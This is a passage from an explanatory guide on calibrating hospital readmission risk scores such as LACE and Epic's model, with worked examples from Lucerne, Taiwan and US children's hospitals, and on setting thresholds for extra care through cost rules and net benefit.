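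| Does the study report the AUROC and, where appropriate, compare it with a known model's? | 74 |
| Did every input exist at the moment of prediction? | Not counted |
| Are all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split? | Not counted |
| Did anyone test the finished model on later patients and at another hospital? | Not counted |
| Does the study give the number of readmissions in the test set, with margins of error? | Not counted |

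A hospital can answer several of these questions itself by running the new model and LACE on last year's discharges, using only the information available at the time, and counting readmissions the same way for both. If the new model ranks patients no better than LACE in that test, a higher published AUROC is no reason to buy it.

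## Checking that predicted risks are correct

A hospital can compare the AUROCs of a new model and LACE on last year's discharges to see which one ranks patients better. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a patient with a predicted risk of 20% really has a one-in-five chance of being readmitted.

Suppose a hospital offers a home visit to everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. LACE put the woman with pneumonia at 14.4%, so she would not get one. Suppose a second model doubles every patient's predicted odds of readmission (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning). It has the same AUROC as LACE, but it puts her risk at 25.2%, so she would get a visit, as would everyone whom LACE put above about 11%.

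*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year heart disease risk on two million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better but overestimated their risk, so doctors using it would treat almost twice as many men.

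### Average, slope and curve

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. The least strict compares the average predicted risk with the observed readmission rate. If the average prediction for 1,000 patients is 18% and 150 of them (15%) are readmitted, the model overestimates risk by three percentage points on average.

A model's average predicted risk can be close to the actual readmission rate even when the model cannot distinguish patients who will return from those who will not. *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance* tested a readmission score from Epic, the company whose records system many hospitals use, on 467 patients who went home on intravenous or other injected antibiotics. The average score at discharge was 16.9, not far from the 20.1% of patients who had an unplanned readmission. But the average was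 17.2 for patients who returned and 16.8 for those who did not, so the score did not separate the two groups.

The second level uses the calibration intercept and slope. An analyst takes each patient's predicted risk $\hat p$ and fits a logistic regression to what actually happened, with the prediction as the only input:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{readmitted})}{1-P(\text{readmitted})} = \alpha + \beta \,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

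If the predictions are right, the intercept $\alpha$ is 0 and the slope $\beta$ is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. With $\alpha = -0.4$ and $\beta = 0.7$, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of 7.9%, those at 20% have 20.3%, and those at 50% have 40%. The average prediction could still be about right, because errors at the low and high ends can cancel out. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average.

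Researchers estimate the intercept in two ways, and the results are not comparable. If they fix the slope at 1, a negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk overall. If they estimate the intercept and slope together, the intercept describes the error only for patients with a predicted risk of 50%, and most hospitals have few such patients.

The calibration slope should be read together with the intercept, because a model that predicted twice the correct odds for every patient would still have a perfect slope of 1. However, Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

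The third level is the calibration curve, which plots observed rates against predicted risks. In the simplest version, the analyst divides patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who returned. A smoothed curve avoids the arbitrary groups. Van Calster's team suggests including at least 200 patients who returned and 200 who did not, which means about 1,330 discharges if 15% return. The extra data is useful because the curve can bend away from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1.

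At the fourth level, the predicted risk is correct for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian. A model that passes the third level can still overestimate risk for one group of patients and underestimate it for another.

### Epic's model in Lucerne

Epic's first model for unplanned readmission is a logistic regression with 27 inputs. Epic developed it on more than 275,000 admissions at 26 American hospitals, where 16.9% of patients returned within 30 days. In *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index*, Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021) tested it on 23,116 patients discharged in 2018 from the Cantonal Hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland. They also tested LACE+, an extended version of LACE, and the Swiss SQLape model.

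In Lucerne, 5.1% of patients were readmitted. The Epic model's average prediction was 8.3%, which partly accounted for these patients being healthier but was still too high. Its calibration intercept was −0.542 and its calibration slope was 1.105. Since $e^{-0.542}$ is 0.58, patients' actual odds of readmission were a little over half the predicted odds. The table shows the patients in ten equal groups, from lowest to highest predicted risk.

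| Group | Epic: predicted | Epic: observed | LACE+: predicted | LACE+: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 7.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 7 | 8.2% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 7.5% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
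| 10 | 20.0% | 15.5% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

The three models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.692 for Epic, 0.703 for LACE+ and 0.705 for SQLape. But if the hospital had offered a programme to everyone with a predicted risk above 10.2%, twice its average rate, the Epic model would have selected 22% of patients, LACE+ 4% and SQLape 2%.

The figures from Hwang's group don't support their conclusion that calibration was poor for the Epic model but acceptable for LACE+ and SQLape. LACE+ had an intercept of 0.605 and a slope of 0.798, and SQLape had 0.550 and 0.759. Both underestimated risk about as much as the Epic model overestimated it, and their slopes were further from 1. SQLape's predictions were bound to be too low because it predicts only potentially avoidable readmissions, and the study counted all unplanned ones.

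Some of the Epic model's error may also come from how the study counted stays and readmissions. It included only returns to the same hospital, which misses about 10% of Swiss readmissions, and only each patient's first stay, which leaves out the later stays of people who return often. Adding back the missing 10% would raise the observed rate to about 5.7%, still well below 8.3%.

Later studies have added little on this question. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined five studies of the readmission model, covering 145,595 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.70, against the 0.73 that Epic reports. They could not combine calibration results because most of the 22 studies in their review, which covered several Epic models, reported none. An Epic spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical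 decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had largely tested first-generation models and that hospitals can customise some of the current ones.

### What single-number measures hide

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a table like the one from Lucerne in one number. The analyst takes the gap between the average prediction $\bar p_k$ and the observed rate $\bar y_k$ in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of patients $n_k$:

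$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_k - \bar p_k\bigr|$$

The ECE in Lucerne was 3.2 percentage points for the Epic model and 2.2 for LACE+. One model's predictions were too high and the other's too low, but ECE doesn't distinguish between these errors. Because ECE is an average over all patients, it also gives little weight to the few who might get extra care. A model that was exactly right for 90% of patients and 20 points too high for the 10% with the highest predicted risks would have an ECE of 2 points, lower than either model in Lucerne.

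Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the number of groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. A model that gives every patient the average risk has an ECE of zero.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends checking whether a measure is "proper", meaning that the correct probabilities give the best expected result. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and actual outcome, is proper, but it combines calibration and ranking in one number.

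In Lucerne, where 5.1% of patients returned, the Epic model's Brier score was 0.0484. Giving everyone the average risk would have scored 0.0485, so by this measure the model was hardly better than no model. Hwang and colleagues instead compare its score with 0.25, the score of an uninformative model, but that benchmark applies only when half of all patients return. The Epic model did rank patients, but its overestimates cancelled nearly all the benefit. Closing the gaps in the table would lower its Brier score by about 0.0011, to 0.0473, which matches SQLape's score. That change looks tiny, even though it would correct predictions that were up to 2.4 times the observed rate.

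*Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, an Australian study, calls LACE's Brier score of 0.15 reasonable. But predicting the average risk for every patient would score about the same in a hospital where 18% or 19% of patients are readmitted.

The same study cites the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers across groups and gives a p-value. LACE passed it with p = 0.088. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test because its groups are arbitrary, it often misses errors in small samples, and the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of an error. In Lucerne, all three models failed the test with p < 0.001, whether their predictions were too high or too low.

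### The same models at 48 children's hospitals

A test at one hospital can't show how much calibration varies from place to place. In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested three models from one American children's hospital on 851,499 discharges in 2019 from that hospital and 47 others. One model covered children with no hospital stay in the past six months, another those with at least one, and the third young infants.

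| Model | AUROC when built | AUROC at home hospital, 2019 | Median AUROC elsewhere | Other hospitals with adequate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent stay | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 9 of 47 |
| Recent stay | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 3 of 47 |
| Young infants | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 9 of 47 |

The model for children with a recent stay ranked patients best but was adequately calibrated at the fewest hospitals. Its predictions were too high at some hospitals and too low at others, so no single correction would have fixed them everywhere. Differences in readmission rates probably explain part of this. For young infants, the rate was 11.1% at the home hospital and 7.6% across the other hospitals.

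The counts probably make the models look worse than they were. The investigators treated calibration as adequate if the intercept and slope did not differ significantly from 0 and 1, and this test can detect smaller differences at hospitals with more readmissions. The model for recent stays was tested on about 1,090 readmissions per hospital, and the infant model on about 320. Some of the recent-stay model's 44 failures may therefore have been too small to matter on a ward. Carroll's group still recommends that hospitals validate and recalibrate such models locally before using them.

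### Training on a rebalanced sample

Developers can also damage calibration by balancing their training data. Because most patients do not return to hospital, many developers train on a sample with equal numbers of patients who did and did not. They may randomly drop patients who did not return (undersampling), copy patients who did (oversampling), or create artificial returning patients by blending the records of real ones (SMOTE). Giving returning patients extra weight in training has much the same effect as copying them.

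Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients are readmitted, which matches the 15% rate among the 30,000 patients in *Deployment Aware 30 Day Readmission Prediction*. Undersampling keeps all 150 and a random 150 of the other 850, or 17.6% of them. Now consider 100 patients whose true risk is 30%. The sample keeps all 30 who are readmitted but only about 12.4 of the other 70. Readmitted patients then make up 30 of the 42.4 in the training data, so the model learns a risk of 71% instead of 30%.

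The same thing happens to every patient. Moving from a true readmission rate $\pi$ to a 50/50 sample multiplies the odds by

$$k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = \frac{0.85}{0.15} = 5.67$$

| True risk | Odds | Odds × 5.67 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 15% | 0.176 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.429 | 2.43 | 71% |

The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But if the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, it will flag everyone whose true risk is above 4.2%.

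To correct a prediction $q$ from such a model, divide its odds by $k$ and convert back to a probability:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + k\,(1-q)}$$

A prediction of 50% becomes $0.50 / (0.50 + 5.67 \times 0.50)$, or 15%. A prediction of 71% becomes 30%. The rate $\pi$ must be the rate in the data the developer sampled from. If the hospital's own rate is different, the corrected predictions may still need adjustment.

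The formula is exact only if the sampling changed nothing except the proportions. SMOTE also changes what the returning patients look like, and a flexible model may memorise copied patients. The language-model system KAMELEON also makes its final prediction with a forest trained on balanced samples. Only 3.8% of its patients returned, so $k$ would be about 25 and a patient of average risk would get a prediction near 50%. A hospital would have to apply the formula and also check the probabilities against outcomes.

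Rebalancing does not seem to bring any benefit in return. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, covering outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar. They used both the original data and 50/50 samples, and tested every model on patients in their natural proportions. The AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

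None of the ten datasets involved readmission, but *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* also reports worse performance and calibration with SMOTE. Developers usually rebalance so that the model catches more of the patients who return. Andersen and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold on a well-calibrated model can often do this without retraining. They also cite simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully correct models trained on rebalanced data.

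### Four ways to repair the probabilities

| Repair | What it changes | Data it needs | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Adds one number to every patient's log-odds | About 200 readmissions | None |
| Platt scaling | Also stretches or shrinks the log-odds | At least 200 readmissions, across the range of predictions | None, if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | Replaces each prediction using a rising staircase | Thousands of discharges, with many at high risk | Slight, because it creates ties |
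| Refitting | Re-estimates the weight of every input | Enough to build a model from scratch | Can improve or worsen it |

The data needs for the first three repairs are rough guides. They depend on how precise the hospital wants its probabilities to be.

When the slope is close to 1, as it was for the Epic model in Lucerne, the natural fix is a new intercept. Adding −0.542 to a patient's log-odds turns a predicted 20% into 12.7% and a predicted 10% into 6.1%. This method requires estimating only one number, so it works with little data. With 200 readmissions at a rate of 15%, a corrected risk of 15% would be uncertain by about two percentage points either way from chance alone, and with 50 readmissions by about four.

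Platt scaling fits both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the calibration formula and replaces each prediction with the formula's output. It suits models whose predictions are too extreme. In the earlier example, with an intercept of −0.4 and a slope of 0.7, it would lower a predicted 50% to 40% and raise a predicted 5% to 7.9%. Because it adjusts only the intercept and slope, it cannot correct a calibration curve that bends in several places.

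Isotonic regression sorts patients by predicted risk and fits the step function that best matches their outcomes without ever decreasing. It can follow almost any shape that never decreases. If patients with a predicted risk of 12% were readmitted more often than patients at 14%, it merges the two groups and gives them one rate. Each step's rate depends only on the patients in that step, so it can be unstable where there are few patients, as is usually the case among those at highest risk, who matter most. A step with 100 patients and an observed rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

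None of these three methods can fix a model that doesn't rank patients by risk, such as the Epic score among the patients on antibiotics. Such a model needs refitting, perhaps with new inputs. Van Calster's team recommends refitting only with relatively large samples. According to Patel's group, Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters for adapting the second version of its sepsis model to a local population.

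A health system can also leave the score unchanged and tell staff how often local patients with similar scores were readmitted. RWJBarnabas Health's *Unplanned Readmission Risk Stratification Tool*, a one-page briefing for staff, gives observed rates for a locally tuned version of the Epic score. About half of the patients with a score of 41 or more were readmitted, a third of those with 23 to 40, and a quarter of those with 15 to 22. The rate in this last group is higher than its scores, so a nurse who read a score of 15 as a 15% risk would probably underestimate the risk. Broad bands are easy to explain, but they assign the same risk to a patient who scores 23 and one who scores 40.

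### A recalibrated model in Taiwan

Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, included the repair in their model from the start. They had records of 41,935 discharges from one hospital in Taiwan. After excluding patients who died in hospital, they developed the model on 19,890 discharges from 2017 and tested it on 21,081 from 2018. The model is a random forest with five inputs: age group, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and discharge destination.

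Predictions for patients in the training data tend to be too confident, so fitting Platt scaling to them would be a mistake. Po's team divided the 2017 discharges into five parts and predicted the outcomes in each part with a forest trained on the other four. They fitted the scaling to these predictions, retrained the forest on the whole year, and applied both to the 2018 discharges.

The predicted risks were close to correct. In 2018 the average predicted risk was 21.8% and the observed rate was 20.7%, with a calibration intercept of −0.117 and a slope of 0.974. The Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.164 for predicting the average risk for every patient. The hospital's existing yes-or-no flag scored 0.323, because a flag counts as a prediction of 100% and no flag as 0%.

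| Predicted risk | Share of discharges | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.6% | 48.0% | 6.5% |
| 12.6% to 30.1% | 29.7% | 18.5% |
| 30.1% to 77.5% | 17.7% | 47.3% |
| 77.5% or more | 4.5% | 81.1% |

These probabilities are correct for the outcome the hospital recorded, but that outcome includes planned returns. One diagnosis group marked the stay as a planned admission or discharge, and 74% of its 2,411 discharges led to a return. These returns made up about two-fifths of all returns in 2018. When the investigators removed the group and refitted the model, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.726, but the slope was still good at 0.936. A nurse who called patients with a predicted risk of 77.5% or more might therefore reach many people whose return was already planned.

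A calibration check also can't detect a wrongly recorded outcome. An earlier version of the analysis reported a readmission rate of 9.7% because it counted only returns on days 15 to 30. The investigators found the mistake when they audited the raw data, and adding the returns from days 1 to 14 raised the rate to 20.8%. A model trained and tested on the incorrect outcome data could have had a perfect calibration curve while missing about half of the readmissions. Hospitals should therefore compare the readmission rate in the test data with a figure from another source, such as their billing department.

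### Testing a repair on local patients

A hospital that recalibrates a risk score should test it on patients discharged after those used for the recalibration. If it fits a new intercept and checks it on the same discharges, the average predicted risk will automatically match the observed readmission rate, much as it did in the 2017 study of the HOSPITAL score.

The Lucerne data allow a rough test of whether a correction based on older data still works. In late 2019, Epic's own software calculated scores for 7,071 patients in the hospital. The average predicted risk at 8 a.m. on the day of discharge was 7.3%, but only 4.3% of patients were readmitted. Correcting the scores with the intercept from the 2018 patients lowers the average prediction to about 4.4%. So the 2018 correction would still have worked a year later, at least on average.

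A hospital can carry out a fuller test in five steps:

1. Take a year of discharges, with the scores as they stood when staff would have used them, and count readmissions in the way the hospital intends to use.
2. Fit a new intercept and Platt scaling on the first eight months. Try isotonic regression only if there are thousands of discharges.
3. Apply each repair, unchanged, to the last four months, once the 30 days after the final discharge have passed.
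4. Compare the average, slope and curve for each version, including the original model. Keep the simplest repair that does about as well as the others.
5. Look closely at patients near the percentage that triggers care. If that is 20%, about a fifth of the patients with corrected risks between 15% and 25% should return.

The fifth step needs many patients. With 300 in that range and a true readmission rate of 20%, the observed rate could fall anywhere from about 15.5% to 24.5% by chance, so a hospital with fewer patients may have to combine data from more months.

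The test year should also predate any programme that used the score. If extra care has already prevented some readmissions among high-scoring patients, a correct model will seem to overestimate their risk, and recalibrating it will lower the scores of the patients the programme is helping.

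## Setting the threshold for extra care

Even when a patient's estimated risk of 20% is correct, a nurse needs a threshold to decide whether to book a home visit. The hospital has to choose that threshold. It can use a statistical rule, start from the number of places in its programme, or weigh the consequences of missing a patient who will return against those of enrolling one who will not.

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and readmits 150 of them within 30 days. Suppose also that its risk score is well calibrated and that its transitional care programme prevents 20% of the readmissions that would otherwise occur among enrolled patients. The table shows five possible thresholds.

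| Threshold | Flagged | Flagged, would return | Flagged, would not return | Missed | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 750 | 140 | 610 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 550 | 126 | 424 | 24 | 0.34 |
| 15% | 400 | 108 | 292 | 42 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 200 | 70 | 130 | 80 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 125 | 0.14 |

At 25%, staff enrol 200 patients and prevent 14 readmissions, a number needed to treat of about 14.

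### The Youden index

Many researchers pick the threshold with the highest Youden index:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Sensitivity is the true positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. In the example, the index is highest at 15%.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that Youden's index treats both kinds of mistake as equally undesirable only when half of all patients have the event, which corrects Youden's own 1950 description. Here, flagging one more returning patient raises sensitivity by 1/150, while one more needless flag lowers specificity by 1/850. A hospital that uses the index therefore accepts up to 5.7 needless enrolments for each additional returning patient it reaches.

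That figure is set entirely by the readmission rate, so it would be about 19 in Lucerne, where 5.1% of patients returned, and about 4 at the hospital in Taiwan, where 20.7% did. The formula doesn't include costs, so the threshold is the same whether the programme is one phone call or a month of home visits. Smits objects to using the index by default, but accepts it for some purposes, such as screening for a rare condition when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor.

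Choosing the threshold with the fewest mistakes has a similar flaw, because it counts a missed patient and a needless flag as equally bad. At a 25% threshold the hospital makes 210 mistakes, but it would make only 150 by flagging nobody. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) add in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that thresholds derived from small datasets can change from one sample to the next.

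### A fixed number of places

A hospital with 50 places per 1,000 discharges can enrol the 50 highest-scoring patients, which puts the threshold at 40% in the example. This needs only a good ranking, but it assumes that the programme is the right size. A manager cannot use it to decide whether the last place was worth filling or whether the hospital should hire another nurse.

Staff schedules also affect who gets a place. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, simulated a clinician who saw up to eight surgical patients every Monday at a Los Angeles hospital. When using LACE, the clinician saw 91 patients who later returned through the emergency department. The number rose to 155 with a regression model that used no blood tests.

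The two scores ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.728. But LACE was available only on the day of discharge, so the clinician had to choose among patients going home that Monday. The regression score was available from the end of surgery, so the clinician could choose from many more patients. When the clinician worked five days a week, the gap narrowed to 456 against 502.

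In the simulation, expanding capacity from two days a week to five with the best model, which included blood tests, raised staff costs by about $309,000. The net saving rose by only about $55,000, assuming the programme prevented 10% of readmissions.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose enrolling a patient costs $800 and a readmission costs $16,000. For a patient with risk $p$, the programme prevents a readmission with probability $0.2p$, so it saves an average of $3,200p$ dollars. That exceeds $800 when $p$ is above 25%. In general, the threshold is

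$$p^* = \frac{c}{e\,C}$$

where $c$ is the cost of enrolling one patient, $e$ is the share of readmissions the programme prevents and $C$ is the cost of a readmission.

Harms and benefits need not be measured in dollars. For a model that predicts ovarian cancer, Wynants and colleagues used rates of death and severe complications. They set the harm of a needless operation at 5 and the benefit of finding a cancer at 80, which gives a threshold of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A hospital without cost figures can ask its staff how many needless enrolments they would accept to reach one patient who would be readmitted. An answer of three gives a threshold of 25%, and nine gives 10%.

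Nursing hours are limited, so flagging a patient who doesn't need extra care can leave a sicker patient without it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, give priority to avoiding missed patients because they treat a needless flag as only a waste of resources, which leaves out this harm.

### Net benefit

At the threshold $p$, enrolling a patient is exactly break-even. If enrolling someone who would return brings a benefit $B$, and enrolling someone who would not does harm $H$, then $pB = (1-p)H$, so $H/B = p/(1-p)$. Counting each returning patient as 1 and each needless enrolment as $-H/B$ gives the net benefit for $n$ patients:

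$$\text{NB} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a 25% threshold, three needless enrolments cancel out the benefit of enrolling one returning patient. The score's net benefit is $0.070 - 0.130 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.027$. Enrolling everyone gives $0.150 - 0.850 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -0.133$, and enrolling no one gives 0. A net benefit of 0.027 is equivalent to finding 27 returning patients per 1,000 with no needless enrolments.

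The 14 prevented readmissions save $224,000 and the 200 enrolments cost $160,000, so the hospital gains $64,000. Enrolling everyone would prevent 30 readmissions, but the hospital would lose $320,000.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves that a score beats enrolling no one exactly when the readmission rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and beats enrolling everyone exactly when the rate among unflagged patients is below it. In the example, these rates are 35% and 10% and the threshold is 25%, so the score beats both alternatives.

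With only 200 flagged patients, the margin of error runs from about 28% to 42% for the 35% figure, and from about 0.009 to 0.044 for the net benefit. Hoessly recommends publishing such margins. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that a decision-maker should generally take the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant. They consider margins of error useful for deciding whether to do more research, which is the decision a hospital faces when it chooses between buying a score now and testing it for another year.

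### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for enrolling everyone and enrolling no one. These are the points for the example, where enrolling no one always scores 0:

| Threshold | Needless enrolments that cancel one returning patient | Net benefit, score | Net benefit, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.079 | 0.056 |
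| 15% | 5.7 | 0.056 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.027 | −0.133 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.008 | −0.417 |

The hospital should decide which thresholds are reasonable before it looks at the curve. If enrolling a patient might cost from $480 to $1,280, the reasonable thresholds run from 15% to 40%, and using the score is the best option across that range. If the programme is a set of phone calls costing $160 per patient, the threshold is 5%, and using the score is barely better than calling everyone.

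The threshold has to come from the harms and benefits of the care, so it would be a mistake to pick 5% because the net benefit is highest there. Vickers and colleagues call choosing a threshold this way a fundamental misunderstanding. Each row also values a needless enrolment differently. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefits at different thresholds are comparable only under specific assumptions.

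The Youden index favours a threshold that flags 400 patients instead of 200. At the hospital's actual costs, flagging the extra 200 lowers the net benefit from 0.027 to 0.011. Those 200 include 38 who would return to hospital, so the hospital would spend $160,000 on the whole group to save about $122,000.

Published decision curves sometimes omit the comparison with enrolling everyone. For their week-by-week predictions at the Mayo Clinic, Alkayali and colleagues compared the models only with enrolling no one, so their curves cannot show whether a cheap programme should cover everybody. The range of thresholds also matters. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, a study of patients with diabetes, plots thresholds from 1% to 30% as clinically plausible. At 1%, a hospital would accept 99 needless enrolments for each enrolled patient who would be readmitted,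 which only a very cheap measure could justify.

Decision curves also assume that every flagged patient gets a place. If the hospital has only 100 places for its 200 flagged patients and fills them in order of discharge, the net benefit halves to 0.013. Giving the places to the highest scorers would raise it to about 0.020. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit under such limits the "realized net benefit" in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, and give formulas for calculating it before a hospital starts using a model.

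### If the programme works half as well

If the programme prevents 10% of readmissions instead of 20%, enrolling the 200 patients prevents seven readmissions and the hospital loses $48,000. The break-even threshold doubles to a 50% risk of readmission. At that threshold, each enrolled patient who would not have returned offsets one who would have, so the net benefit of flagging the same 200 patients is −0.060. Even enrolling only the 50 patients with risks above 40%, half of whom return, would just break even.

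The programme's effect changes only the threshold, so the hospital reads the same decision curve at a different point. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

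If a programme prevents no readmissions, no threshold makes it worthwhile, however well the score predicts. The calculation also assumes that the programme cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion. If the sickest patients respond least, the hospital would do better to choose patients by predicted benefit.

### If the scores are wrong

Suppose the score overstates every patient's odds of readmission by a factor of two. Staff who apply a 25% threshold will then flag everyone whose true risk is above 14%, or roughly the 400 patients in the 15% row, and the net benefit falls to about 0.011. If the model was instead trained on a sample in which half the patients were readmitted, and its scores were never corrected, a displayed 25% means a true risk of 5.6%. Staff would flag about 750 patients, for a net benefit of about −0.063 and a loss of about $152,000.

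Scores that are too low can also do harm. With the $160 phone calls and a threshold of 5%, a score that halves each patient's odds of readmission would flag only those whose true risk is above about 10%. Of the 450 patients left out, 24 (5.3%) would return, so the hospital would do slightly better to call everyone. Hoessly explains that overestimated risks are most likely to make a score worse than enrolling no one when the threshold is above the average readmission rate, while underestimated risks are most likely to make it worse than enrolling everyone when the threshold is below that rate.

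Millard and colleagues suggest plotting the score's net benefit alongside the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve. For the score that doubles the odds, the difference at a 25% threshold would be 0.016, which the hospital could gain by recalibrating the score, without a new model.

### Heart failure patients in Washington

*Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014) was an early study that combined a readmission model with a cost rule. Using records of Medicare patients with heart failure at a large hospital in Washington, D.C., the investigators built a regression model on 793 hospital stays and tested it on 379 later ones. Its AUROC on the later stays was 0.66, compared with 0.59 for LACE.

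A readmission cost $13,679 on average. The rule recommended the programme for patients whose expected saving was greater than the programme's cost. The investigators calculated the savings for a range of programme costs and effects. The table shows the results for a programme that prevents 35% of readmissions, with thresholds worked out from the formula above.

| Programme cost per patient | Threshold | Saving, model | Saving, LACE | Saving, everyone | Readmissions prevented, model |
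|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 6% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 35.0% |
| $800 | 17% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 31.4% |
| $1,300 | 27% | 3.8% | 0.5% | −3.2% | 18.2% |
| $1,800 | 38% | 0.8% | 0.0% | −17.8% | 7.3% |

The savings are percentages of the total cost of readmissions, about $1.29 million. When the programme is cheap, enrolling everyone is as good as using a model, and when it is very expensive, hardly anyone qualifies, so the model helps most in between. At $1,300 per patient, the figures imply that the model would have enrolled about 143 patients and saved about $49,000, while LACE would have selected only about 20 patients.

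These are calculations on old records, and no patient received the programme. The saving also depends on who pays for the readmission. Almost half of the returns in the test group were to other hospitals. If the Washington hospital had counted only returns to its own wards, the threshold for the $1,300 programme would have risen from 27% to about 52%.

The rule that saves the most money can prevent fewer readmissions than enrolling everyone. For an $800 programme that prevents 25% of readmissions, enrolling only the patients selected by the model would have saved 5.4% of costs and prevented 17.4% of readmissions. Enrolling everyone would have saved only 1.5% of costs but prevented 25% of readmissions, about seven more. Preventing each of those seven would have cost the hospital about $7,000 after subtracting the bills it avoided. Bayati and colleagues note that a hospital can add a penalty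 for poor care to the cost of a readmission, which lowers the threshold, but their own figure included only financial costs.

### Using local costs

*Integrating economic considerations into cutpoint selection may help align clinical decision support* (Parsons, Blythe and colleagues, 2023) used simulation to test a threshold chosen to give the best balance of money and health in a particular setting. For readmission to intensive care, with a readmission rate of 2.5% and an AUROC of 0.70, this threshold was the best or close to the best of the methods compared. It also still performed well when the model was poorly calibrated.

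A hospital can make a similar calculation from the ratio of two costs. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the share of event costs that a programme saves as

$$\text{saving} = R\left(e - \frac{k}{\text{PPV}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the share of returning patients whom staff flag and $k$ is the programme's cost divided by the cost of a readmission. In the 1,000-discharge example, $k$ is $800/$16,000, or 0.05, and the saving is $0.467 \times (0.20 - 0.05/0.35)$, or 2.7% of the $2.4 million that readmissions would cost. This is the same $64,000 as before.

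A hospital can choose a cut-off by trying one after another and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This works even with uncalibrated scores, because it calculates costs from what happened to patients instead of from the predicted risks. But the result partly reflects chance in one set of patients, so the hospital should check the chosen cut-off on later discharges. It should also repeat the calculation when its costs change.

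## Checking the score in subgroups

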